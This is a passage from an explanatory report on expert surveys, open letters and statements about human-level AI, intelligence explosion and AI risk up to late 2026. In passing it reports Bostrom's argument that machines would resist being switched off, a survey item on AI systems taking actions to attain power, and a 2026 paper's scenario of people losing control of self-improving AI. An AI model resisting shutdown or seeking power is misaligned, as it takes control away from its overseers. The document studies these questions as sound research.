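The answers imply a chance of an explosion by a particular date only when combined. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2047, and gives explosive progress a 20 percent chance of following within two years. She should put the chance of explosive progress by 2049 at 0.50 × 0.20, or 10 percent, at least. At 10 percent, she would still say no if a pollster asked whether she expected an explosion by then.

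Respondents' estimates in 2023 also implied that AI would help with its own development long before it could take over the work. They gave at least even odds that by 2028 a system could download a language model and fine-tune it (train it further) when given a one-sentence instruction. They expected to wait about 12 years for a system that could replicate a high-quality machine learning paper and 19 years for one that could research and write such a paper.

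### How much harm researchers expected

The surveys asked about the consequences of HLMI separately from its speed. In 2016 the median probability was 20 percent for an extremely good outcome and 5 percent for an extremely bad one, such as human extinction. In 2023 the median for an extremely bad outcome was still 5 percent, but the mean had fallen to 9 percent from 14 percent in 2022. About 68 percent of participants thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

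Nearly half of these optimists also gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. When Grace and colleagues asked directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. The median was 9 percent among people who had thought a great deal about the subject and 5 percent among those who had thought about it little. Thinking about the danger may make it seem more likely, or worried people may think about it more.

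The researchers estimated the chance that some advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. The median estimate was at least 50% for every trait except taking actions to attain power. More than half of the researchers also thought that people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. The AAAI panel had made a similar assumption about the public in 2009, when it suggested explaining to outsiders why scientists felt comfortable.

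But the researchers also came to take one argument for danger more seriously. Stuart Russell argues that an advanced AI system may give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. In 2016, 39 percent of respondents put this problem in the top two of five categories of importance, and 54 percent did in 2023. Still, some 63 percent of the 2016 respondents considered research on it less valuable at the time than research on other problems in the field, a view close to the AAAI panel's priorities.

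The fourth survey, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024, found higher estimates of the danger. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction or comparable disempowerment rose from 5 to 10 percent on the general version of the question. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The expected date for HLMI moved another five years earlier, to 2042. The expected wait had fallen from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18 in the 2024 survey.

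These figures cover AI's arrival and harm, but not how fast the respondents thought it would improve afterwards. The organisers also believed that the sample probably included too few researchers from frontier laboratories, which have been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds its participants. This is a serious gap in the evidence on an intelligence explosion, because automated AI research would probably begin at these laboratories.

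### Interviews with academics and laboratory staff

Severin Field, Raymond Douglas and David Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical about an intelligence explosion than the people who worked at AI laboratories.

Twenty out of 25 is a striking proportion, but it measures concern, and a researcher can name something as one of the most severe risks while thinking it probably won't happen. Twenty-five people are also too few to show what the profession thinks, particularly if those with strong opinions were more willing to be interviewed. Interviews are better for learning people's reasons and for showing that their disagreement follows a recognisable pattern.

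There are at least two possible explanations for that divide. Laboratory staff may know more, since they use unreleased systems and can see how much of their own work those systems already do. They may also be readier to believe in their employers' products, or may have joined a laboratory because they already expected rapid progress. The interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations.

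*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), by an academic AI researcher, traces academics' caution to the "AI winters", periods when the field had a bad reputation because earlier researchers had promised too much. Academics responded by emphasising rigorous present results over predictions. The author thinks they are still somewhat more cautious than others, but now find it very hard to name a concrete task that AI will surely be unable to do soon. Some even reply that AI will surpass people at every cognitive task before long, but carry on with their lives as before.

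This makes academic scepticism harder to interpret. Researchers trained not to speculate may decline to predict an intelligence explosion even if they have no argument against one. The AAAI panel may also have included such researchers, and its chairs' summary would not have distinguished them from members who had examined the idea and rejected it.

In a separate survey, published in 2025, Field asked 111 AI experts about their objections to arguments for catastrophic risk. They fell broadly into two groups, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. Only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's argument that, whatever their goals, machines would have reasons to resist being switched off. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas, so some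 of their doubt may reflect a lack of interest in the literature. Alternatively, people who find the subject implausible may see no reason to learn its vocabulary.

Researchers may underestimate these divisions. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 44 percent of participants asked said they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, and only 10 percent said "a lot", although their forecasts varied enormously.

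### Panels and polls in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts. It also surveys superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AGI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming that it arrives before 2100. The demanding definition of AGI required AI to outperform very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

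The panel expected some abilities that matter for AI research much sooner. Its median expert thought that by 2030 an AI model would succeed at least 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028. A model that could do a day's programming that reliably would speed up an AI laboratory's work, but people might still have to choose the research questions and judge the results. The experts' date for AGI was twenty years later than their date for this ability, so most of them probably do not expect one to lead quickly to the other.

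An earlier round of the same panel came closer to asking about an intelligence explosion. According to the summary *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the average expert gave a 23 percent chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI reduces years of research to days or weeks, outperforms any human software engineer, writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cures for cancer. Slow progress, in which AI remains a useful assistant, received 28 percent. A commenter on the summary argued that it had seriously misreported the answers to this question, so the 23 percent figure is a poor basis for conclusions about what experts expect.

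The panel's other long-term answers are more moderate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the median expert expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That would be an enormous change, but people have lived through changes that large without losing the ability to predict or control what came next.

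In the most recent poll, conducted online between 1 and 9 October 2026, the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers explicitly about recursive self-improvement. Its definition allowed for a little human involvement. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech, 26.2 percent said that recursive self-improvement already existed and another 21.4 percent expected it within two years. Only 2.9 percent said that it would never happen. About 30 percent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and a third found it somewhat plausible.

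A poll of 103 people by a news site is much weaker evidence than the AI Impacts surveys, and its definition of recursive self-improvement doesn't specify how much human involvement counts as little. Its most useful result is that about a quarter of the researchers thought recursive self-improvement had already begun, but only 5.9 percent thought superintelligence existed. Most of those who believed AI was already improving itself therefore did not think it had gone far beyond the best human experts.

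## How survey design changes the answer

Forecasts for human-level AI differ by decades between surveys, partly because organisers differ in whom they invite, how they define the event, how they word the question and how they combine the answers. Invitees also choose whether to reply. Some of these choices change the result by more than 14 years, which is how much the forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) changed between the 2016 and 2023 surveys.

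### Who counts as an expert

An expert on the future of AI could be someone who builds AI systems, studies catastrophes or has a good record of predicting events. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Grace and colleagues describe, all three groups estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI specialists, 4.75 percent among 15 specialists in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. A newspaper that consulted AI specialists could therefore report a risk about eight times as high as a newspaper that consulted superforecasters would.

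Membership also matters within a single field, as the four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey show:

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Conferences on AGI | 111 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | about 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 2050 |

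The median across all answers was 2040, the same as for people at the AGI conferences and at least eight years earlier than for any other group. There were enough people from the AGI conferences to largely determine this date. When asked which lines of research might contribute most to reaching human-level machine intelligence, 46 percent of them chose whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software, but none of the most cited authors did.

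AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who has recently published at selected leading venues, but it still has to choose the venues. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the 2023 survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, so the forecast could change if more Asian researchers published at these venues, even if nobody changed their mind.

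### Who replies

Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences that two of their survey groups attended, and those groups were the most likely to reply. More than 220 members of the Greek association did not answer, and their opinions could be quite different from those of the 26 who did.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, refused to take part, calling the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If people who share his opinion refuse more often than others, a survey will make the profession look more confident about HLMI than it is. Müller and Bostrom tested this by choosing 28 people who had not replied and urging them by email to respond. Only three did, and the two from the most cited group expected HLMI earlier than that group's median. These replies did not support the concern, but three are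 too few to dismiss it, and the most determined sceptics would probably have ignored the second request too.

The response rate for the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 15 percent. In their preprint, Grace and colleagues describe how they tried to reduce the bias this could cause. They kept the invitations vague about the survey's subject so that people would not decide whether to take part based on it. They also offered everyone 50 dollars, after a trial in which people who were offered money replied much more often. Most of the groups they compared replied at similar rates, but they could not compare opinions about AI because they didn't know the opinions of people who hadn't replied.

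Former AAAI president Tom Dietterich declined to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some required people to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Mitchell ignored her invitation because she was busy, and she suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply.

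The survey's results largely contradict Mitchell's suspicion. Seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes, and neither years in the field nor number of citations significantly affected the predicted date of HLMI. Dietterich's objection is harder to answer, because the survey lacks the opinions of people who reject its assumptions. But about 95 percent of the people who started the survey finished it, so few can have quit partway through in protest.

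### What event they are predicting

In a small poll at a 2009 AGI conference, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked the same 21 people when AI would reach several milestones. The median date was 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds, 2040 for passing the Turing test and 2045 for Nobel-level research. A reporter could have called any of these milestones "human-level AI", so the choice of definition could change the reported date by up to 15 years.

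Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" in their definition of HLMI, which people associate with particular groups. They required a machine to match people in "most professions", and later thought they should have explained this phrase, because it could mean either most of the occupations on a list or the occupations in which most people work. A machine that could replace drivers, shop assistants and office clerks would affect a great many workers but only a few occupations on the list.

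AI Impacts later asked different people about a more demanding kind of HLMI, so the forecast's move from 2040 to 2061 does not show that researchers became more sceptical between 2013 and 2016.

Vague questions cause a different problem. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the 2023 survey. He complained that the questions about extinction did not explain what the AI could do, when it would exist or how it would kill anyone. Two people who both answered 5 percent may have been imagining different disasters.

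### How the question is framed

The largest known framing effect in these surveys comes from describing what seems to be the same event in two ways. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers when HLMI would be feasible and others when "full automation of labor" would be. Full automation means that, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance by 2047 for HLMI and by 2116 for full automation.

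The researchers put full automation 69 years after HLMI, but the two dates should be close together because an occupation consists of tasks. A surgeon, for example, examines patients, plans operations, carries them out and talks to families. If machines can do each of these things better and more cheaply than a person, they can do the surgeon's job. HLMI covers every task, including those that make up every occupation, so full automation should be feasible no later than HLMI.

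Coordinating the tasks in a job is itself a task, so the need for coordination should not explain the difference. Slow employers or protective laws should not explain it either, because respondents to both questions were told to consider what was feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they note other differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The full automation question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own kind of work. Thinking about difficult cases may have made full automation seem more distant. Some people may also have thought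 of physical labour only when the question mentioned occupations, or considered adoption despite being told not to.

The gap exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it isn't an accident of one sample. Students could read that machines may surpass them at everything during their careers, or that this will probably happen after they die, depending on whether a journalist cites the forecast for HLMI or the one for full automation.

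A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of existing. It gave the other half fixed periods, such as 10 or 20 years, and asked for the probability that HLMI would exist by then. Answers to the first version implied a 50 percent chance of HLMI within 17 years, or by roughly 2040, while answers to the second implied the same chance within 34 years, or by roughly 2057. AI Impacts gave the two versions equal weight because it didn't know which was more accurate.

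This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but it is unlikely to explain that change. AI Impacts used both versions in both years, so their effects should largely cancel out in a comparison. Even the longer 2023 forecast, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. The surveys are therefore stronger evidence that researchers' forecasts shortened than they are for any particular date.

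Some critics suspect that the organisers' opinions influence how the questions are framed. AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as a threat to human survival. Katja Grace replied that she had written at length about the arguments against expecting extinction, and that at least one survey should ask researchers whether they consider it a serious risk. The funding is a reason to check the questions, but the two framing effects above would occur whatever the organisers' motives.

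### How many answers become one figure

Suppose three researchers expect HLMI in 2030, 2040 and 2173. Their median is 2040, but their mean is 2081. Müller and Bostrom obtained the same median and mean for a 50 percent chance of HLMI. Because respondents can give dates thousands of years ahead but none before the present, a few very late answers make the mean much later. The median is closer to a typical respondent's answer, but it doesn't show how late some respondents expect HLMI.

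The organisers also have to decide how to count people who answer "never". Müller and Bostrom left them out of the averages. Only seven people chose "never" for a 50 percent chance of HLMI, but 28 of the 170 did for a 90 percent chance. The published median of 2075 for a 90 percent chance therefore describes only the people who named a year. Including the other 28 would have made the median later, unless enough people had answered 2075 to keep it there.

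AI Impacts keeps respondents who answered "never" in its calculation by replacing that answer with 100 million years. It fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers, showing how the probability of HLMI rises over time. It then averages the curves and finds the year in which the average reaches 50 percent. That year can differ from the typical researcher's date. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90 percent chance by 2047 and another gives it 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, though neither thinks the odds are even.

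Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. AI Impacts announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that his code was open for anyone to run their own analysis of the data.

A correct average can still mislead if people misdescribe what it measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* first described its 23 percent figure for "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as a probability. The experts had instead estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled the rapid scenario. An expert who was certain that this share would be 23 percent would see almost no chance of a majority choosing that scenario. The institute corrected its wording after readers complained.

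### Etzioni's poll of the AAAI Fellows

Oren Etzioni's poll combined several of these problems in one question. Etzioni, who ran Paul Allen's AI institute, wanted to test Bostrom's claims about expert opinion. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019), the AAAI sent the anonymous poll on his behalf in March 2016 to 193 of its Fellows, who are honoured for important contributions to AI, usually over at least ten years. Eighty (41 percent) replied. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it.

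| Answer | Fellows | Share | Beyond 25 years or never | Expects it eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% | | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% | | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% | 67.5% | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% | 25% | |
| Total | 80 | 100% | 92.5% | 75% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, under a headline saying that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity. He counted the 92.5 percent who answered "more than 25 years" or "never" as people for whom superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

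Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They suggested that an equally good headline would have been "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". The two headlines differ because Etzioni counted 54 respondents with those who answered "never", while Dafoe and Russell counted the same 54 with those who expected superintelligence sooner.

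The data support Etzioni on the near future. Only six of the 80 Fellows who replied expected superintelligence within 25 years. But this didn't contradict Bostrom. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that more than half of his respondents had put the date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away. Bostrom himself thought the surveys gave too little probability to late dates.

Dafoe and Russell were right that Etzioni's poll contained no evidence about the danger, because he hadn't asked about it. Russell was one of the Fellows who answered "more than 25 years", and he was worried. He and Dafoe argued that most people don't ignore the risks of climate change even though the worst effects are decades away. Müller and Bostrom had asked the most cited authors about harm, and more than half of the 29 who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome.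 The sample was small, but the survey did ask about the danger.

Their own headline was also too strong. The Fellows gave a date rather than a probability, and someone can expect an event without thinking it inevitable. The wording "when do you think we will achieve" may also have encouraged respondents to name a period. The answer "more than 25 years" covers both researchers who expect superintelligence in 2045 and those who expect it in 3000.

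The 113 Fellows who didn't reply could have changed either headline. If they had all answered "never", 69 percent of the 193 Fellows would have given that answer. If they had all given another answer, the share would have been 10 percent. Both extremes are unlikely, but the 25 percent figure describes only the 80 who replied.

Stephen Smith told the White House that most AI researchers doubted the prospects of superintelligence. The Fellows' answers fit this claim if he meant within the next 25 years, but not if he meant ever, because three-quarters of those who replied expected superintelligence eventually.

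Etzioni replied on 2 November 2016 and apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still maintained that people should judge statements about AI risk by data and that his poll had supplied some, but he did not explain how a question about dates could measure risk.

### How the forecasts have turned out

The ten-year period in Etzioni's first answer option ended in March 2026. None of the 80 Fellows had expected superintelligence by then, and only about 6 percent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll of October 2026 thought it existed, so the Fellows' caution about that decade looks justified. Forecasts of HLMI in the 2040s can't be checked yet, so most of the evidence about experts' accuracy comes from smaller achievements.

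In a quick blog post, the research organisation Rethink Priorities compared forecasts from the 2016 AI Impacts survey with events and gave them a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared difference between each probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Perfect foresight scores 0, and on the usual version of the scale, answering 50 percent every time scores 0.25. The surveyed researchers therefore did only slightly better than if they had always answered 50 percent, though the score also depends on how hard the events were to predict.

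More recent forecasts have underestimated progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concerns LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 percent of the hard problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent of one set, matching the forecast for 2030. The institute concluded that its median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress, and said its earlier work had found the same tendency. The benchmark's problems change, however, so systems may score lower on later sets.

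AI researchers do not always seem too cautious. Of 18 tasks that appeared in both the 2016 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, researchers gave later dates for 15 in 2023. Part of this change is automatic, because nobody in 2023 could predict that a task would become feasible in 2020. Still, the 2023 respondents evidently thought their predecessors had been too optimistic about some tasks.

Correctly predicting every benchmark result would not show that a forecaster could predict a singularity. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which language models drafted under the direction of researchers at RAND, notes that the field has no resolved forecasts to show how reliable its AGI predictions are. It adds that leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years, and that test questions sometimes leak into the training data. A system can then score well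 without being equally good at unfamiliar work.

The reply is sound, but it applies to believers as well as sceptics. People's forecasts of progress in programming, whether right or wrong, don't settle whether they are right about an intelligence explosion. The experts' underestimate of that progress is most relevant to the first step of the argument for an explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research. If programming systems improve faster than experts thought, that step could come sooner. Whether progress would then become ten times as fast depends on how much harder each new discovery is than the last, which a programming test doesn't measure.

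## How learned societies and AI companies came to disagree after 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Over the next year researchers, professional bodies and company executives answered one another in open letters. Those who signed the 2023 letters disagreed about which harms deserved attention, and hardly any of them discussed whether an intelligence explosion would happen. The open dispute over whether a singularity is coming, or has already begun, dates from 2025 and 2026.

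### The open letters of 2023

The exchange began on 28 March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them. Signatories included the Canadian neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel of 2008–2009.

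Three days later the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after leaving Google, published a reply. DAIR (2023) dismissed the letter's "powerful digital minds" as imaginary. It argued that real harms were coming from companies exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale to build their products, from the spread of synthetic media, and from a few people gaining power to the detriment of everyone else. The institute wanted regulators to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce.

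DAIR supported its claims about present harms with examples, but did not argue that machines could never design better machines. Its main point was that talk of a future apocalypse draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. One can accept that point and still think superintelligence is possible. But the point is weaker if the danger is likely and close, so whether a singularity will happen matters even to people who would rather discuss present harms.

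In April, 19 past, present and incoming presidents of the AAAI published a letter on its website as individuals, not on behalf of their institutions. They praised AI's contribution to cancer screening and the study of proteins, and worried about errors, bias, privacy, misuse and jobs. They asked governments to pay for university research on large models and asked companies to let academics use theirs. They did not mention superintelligence, extinction or the singularity.

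Selman and his fellow chair Horvitz signed this letter, as did Dietterich and Mitchell, who had been members of their panel. The presidents left out the reassurance that the panel had wanted to give the public, and encouraged work on both the short-term and the longer-term effects of AI. Their letter contains no explicit scepticism, so anyone who cites it as a sceptical verdict is relying on inference. That inference is unsafe, because Selman had signed the pause letter a few days earlier.

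On 22 May, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever published *Governance of superintelligence*. They wrote that within ten years AI systems could conceivably exceed experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They proposed that an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, oversee projects above a certain level of capability. They gave no measurements to support the ten-year figure.

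Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", and compares this risk with pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers among the signatories, including top executives from three of the leading AI companies.

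The statement was short and gave no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen, so signing it committed people to very little. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 1 percent could have signed in good conscience, because a 1 percent chance of eight billion deaths is an expected toll of 80 million, far more than died in the COVID-19 pandemic. The signatures are good evidence that many people in the industry took the danger seriously, but they don't show how many expected an intelligence explosion.

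The British Computer Society, a professional body for people in information technology, took the opposite view in an open letter published on 18 July. The letter called AI a force for good and denied that it was an existential threat to humanity. Taylor (2023) reported in Fortune that more than 1,370 people had signed, including business founders, chief executives and academics. They rejected the idea that superintelligent machines would become "evil robot overlords", which is closer to a film plot than to Good's argument.

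The society's letter argued that AI was not to be feared and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions about how to develop and use it. It called for professional standards and properly funded regulation to help. A person who signed the Statement on AI Risk could agree with that condition. The two groups disagreed about how bad the result might be if people decided badly, and neither offered evidence on that point.

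### The AAAI asks its members

The AAAI (2025) published a much longer document, *Future of AI Research*, in March 2025. Francesca Rossi of IBM, then president of the AAAI, chose 24 experienced researchers to work with her on 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. At least six of them (Dietterich, Etzioni, Horvitz, Selman, Stone and Tambe) had also sat on the 2008–2009 panel. This time the organisers sent a questionnaire to the whole AAAI community, and 475 people answered. About 20 percent were students, 67 percent gave a university as their main affiliation and 19 percent worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

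Their answers about AGI received most of the publicity:

| Subject | Answer |
|---|---|
| Whether scaling up current AI approaches will produce AGI | 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely |
| Whether to halt research on AGI until people can fully control it | 70% opposed a halt |
| Who should own AGI if private companies develop it | 82% favoured public ownership |
| What to give priority | 77% chose systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, 23% the direct pursuit of AGI |

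"Scaling" means training similar systems with more data and computing power. The 76 percent therefore doubted one method. They did not say that AGI was impossible or far away, and the question did not cover what would follow AGI. A researcher who expected a better method in 2028 and one who expected AGI in 300 years could both have been among the 76 percent. An intelligence explosion does not depend on scaling either, because AI systems that became good enough at research could find the missing method themselves.

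Answers reported in another chapter may explain why so many respondents were doubtful. About 62 percent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that at least half of the techniques in a system with human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Language models instead learn patterns from text, so people with that opinion would expect more text and faster chips to be insufficient. Yet the chapter on AI systems with bodies, such as robots, ends with the opinion that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to human-level performance or beyond.

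The 475 respondents did not all answer every question. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent answered those on AI with bodies. The published percentages on ethics fit a group of about 160 people, roughly a third. If the questions on AGI attracted a similar share, the 76 percent figure is based on between 150 and 260 people who chose that topic. AAAI members who find AGI a silly subject may have skipped it, while others may have answered to complain about hype.

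According to the Ukrainian outlet Mezha, 79 percent of respondents agreed that public perceptions of AI's abilities were unrealistic, 90 percent thought that this hindered research, and 74 percent believed that hype was driving the direction of research. These answers concern the systems of the time, so a respondent could think that the public overrated current chatbots and still expect much stronger machines later.

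The 70 percent who opposed a halt are also hard to classify. Some may have thought AGI too distant to worry about, while others may have feared it but judged a halt unenforceable, or wanted its benefits soon. Most respondents to the ethics questions favoured regulation, and support for public ownership exceeded opposition to a halt, so those who opposed a halt did not oppose control in general. TechSpot called this combination of views cautious but forward-moving.

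Journalists simplified the findings, as they had in 2009. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed them to a panel of hundreds of researchers, although the panel had 24 members and the rest had filled in a questionnaire. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* is closer to what the questionnaire asked, but 475 volunteers from one society may not represent "most AI researchers".

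The AAAI has continued the discussion among people who disagree. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) is a recorded discussion of AGI from December 2025, in which Rossi questioned Horvitz, Russell and the German computer scientist Holger Hoos.

### From "might" to "has begun"

Three months after the AAAI's report, Altman published a blog post, *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He wrote that scientists were already telling him they were two or three times as productive as before, and predicted systems capable of new insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. He described the help that AI gives to AI researchers as a "larval" version of recursive self-improvement, but acknowledged that no system was rewriting its own code entirely by itself.

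In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories, who included Bengio and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* quotes the institute's definition of superintelligence as a system that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In their 2023 statements, AI companies had called for inspection and research but not for a ban.

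In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code its staff merged into their software in May. The company thought that in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks, if the trend held. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. He asked for independent evaluators inside the companies, an industry agreement on the pace of progress, and international cooperation.

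Later that month more than 20 authors published a paper on what might follow if AI took over AI research. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, named Hinton, Bengio and scientists from OpenAI and Anthropic among them. The company authors included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă* gives the paper's argument in some detail:

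1. AI systems already contribute to AI research, and companies can put an improved system to work soon after building it.
2. Once these systems reach expert level, a single developer could command a workforce equivalent to millions of leading human researchers.
3. Years of progress might then take months or less. Preliminary evidence suggests that better software alone could bring this about.
4. People could lose control of the systems, and whoever was ahead could gain power over everyone else.
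5. Governments should act beforehand, because after an explosion begins it may be too late.

This repeats Good's argument, adding numbers and leaving out his promise of a last invention. The authors claimed that an intelligence explosion was possible, not that it had started. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research, and governments to find ways to slow the pace and to prepare for an explosion anyway. MK.ru's *Крестные отцы ИИ предупредили о стремительном «интеллектуальном взрыве»* (2026) adds that they called the consequences "uncertain", partly because a leap in technology may have to wait for new supply chains.

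Speaking for himself, Clark went further. On 17 October 2026 he gave a lecture, mostly about sharing the benefits of AI, to economists, bankers and officials at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok. Introducing the text two days later in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote that it was "evident we're in the early stages of the singularity". His reason was that AI was beginning to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously. He called himself both a narrator of these events and one of the people behind them.

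Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, also said in 2026 that "Superintelligence is arriving". According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he was implicitly reacting to a mathematician at Anthropic who believed that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Nobody had verified the proof. Wang thought that coming models could automate AI research and that people might lose control of a superintelligence, but he also told the industry to stop assuming that superintelligence was inevitable.

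Yann LeCun, formerly the best-known AI scientist at Meta, disagrees. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that LeCun considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and is more afraid of a few companies controlling AI, since people will get most of their information through it. He did not co-write the September paper with Hinton and Bengio, although the three shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks.

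### Reports from official and academic panels

Governments have avoided choosing between these positions. The nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a series of reports on the evidence, and Bengio (2026) led more than 100 experts in writing the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated an adviser. The report endorses no particular policy and treats a slowdown, steady progress and a sharp acceleration by 2030 as plausible. In the same year Bengio signed the warning about an intelligence explosion, where he was free to give his own opinion rather than having to summarise evidence on which many experts could agree.

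Stanford's One Hundred Year Study (AI100) moved closer to the worried side in November 2026. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, another member of the AAAI's 2025 panel, led its third report, and Sheila McIlraith, from the 2008–2009 panel, now chairs the study's standing committee. Smith (2026), in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*, lists the report's 12 main conclusions, including that risks once regarded as pure science fiction are now emerging. Another is that few people had predicted where AI would be by 2026, and that the next five years could be just as surprising if the pace continues.

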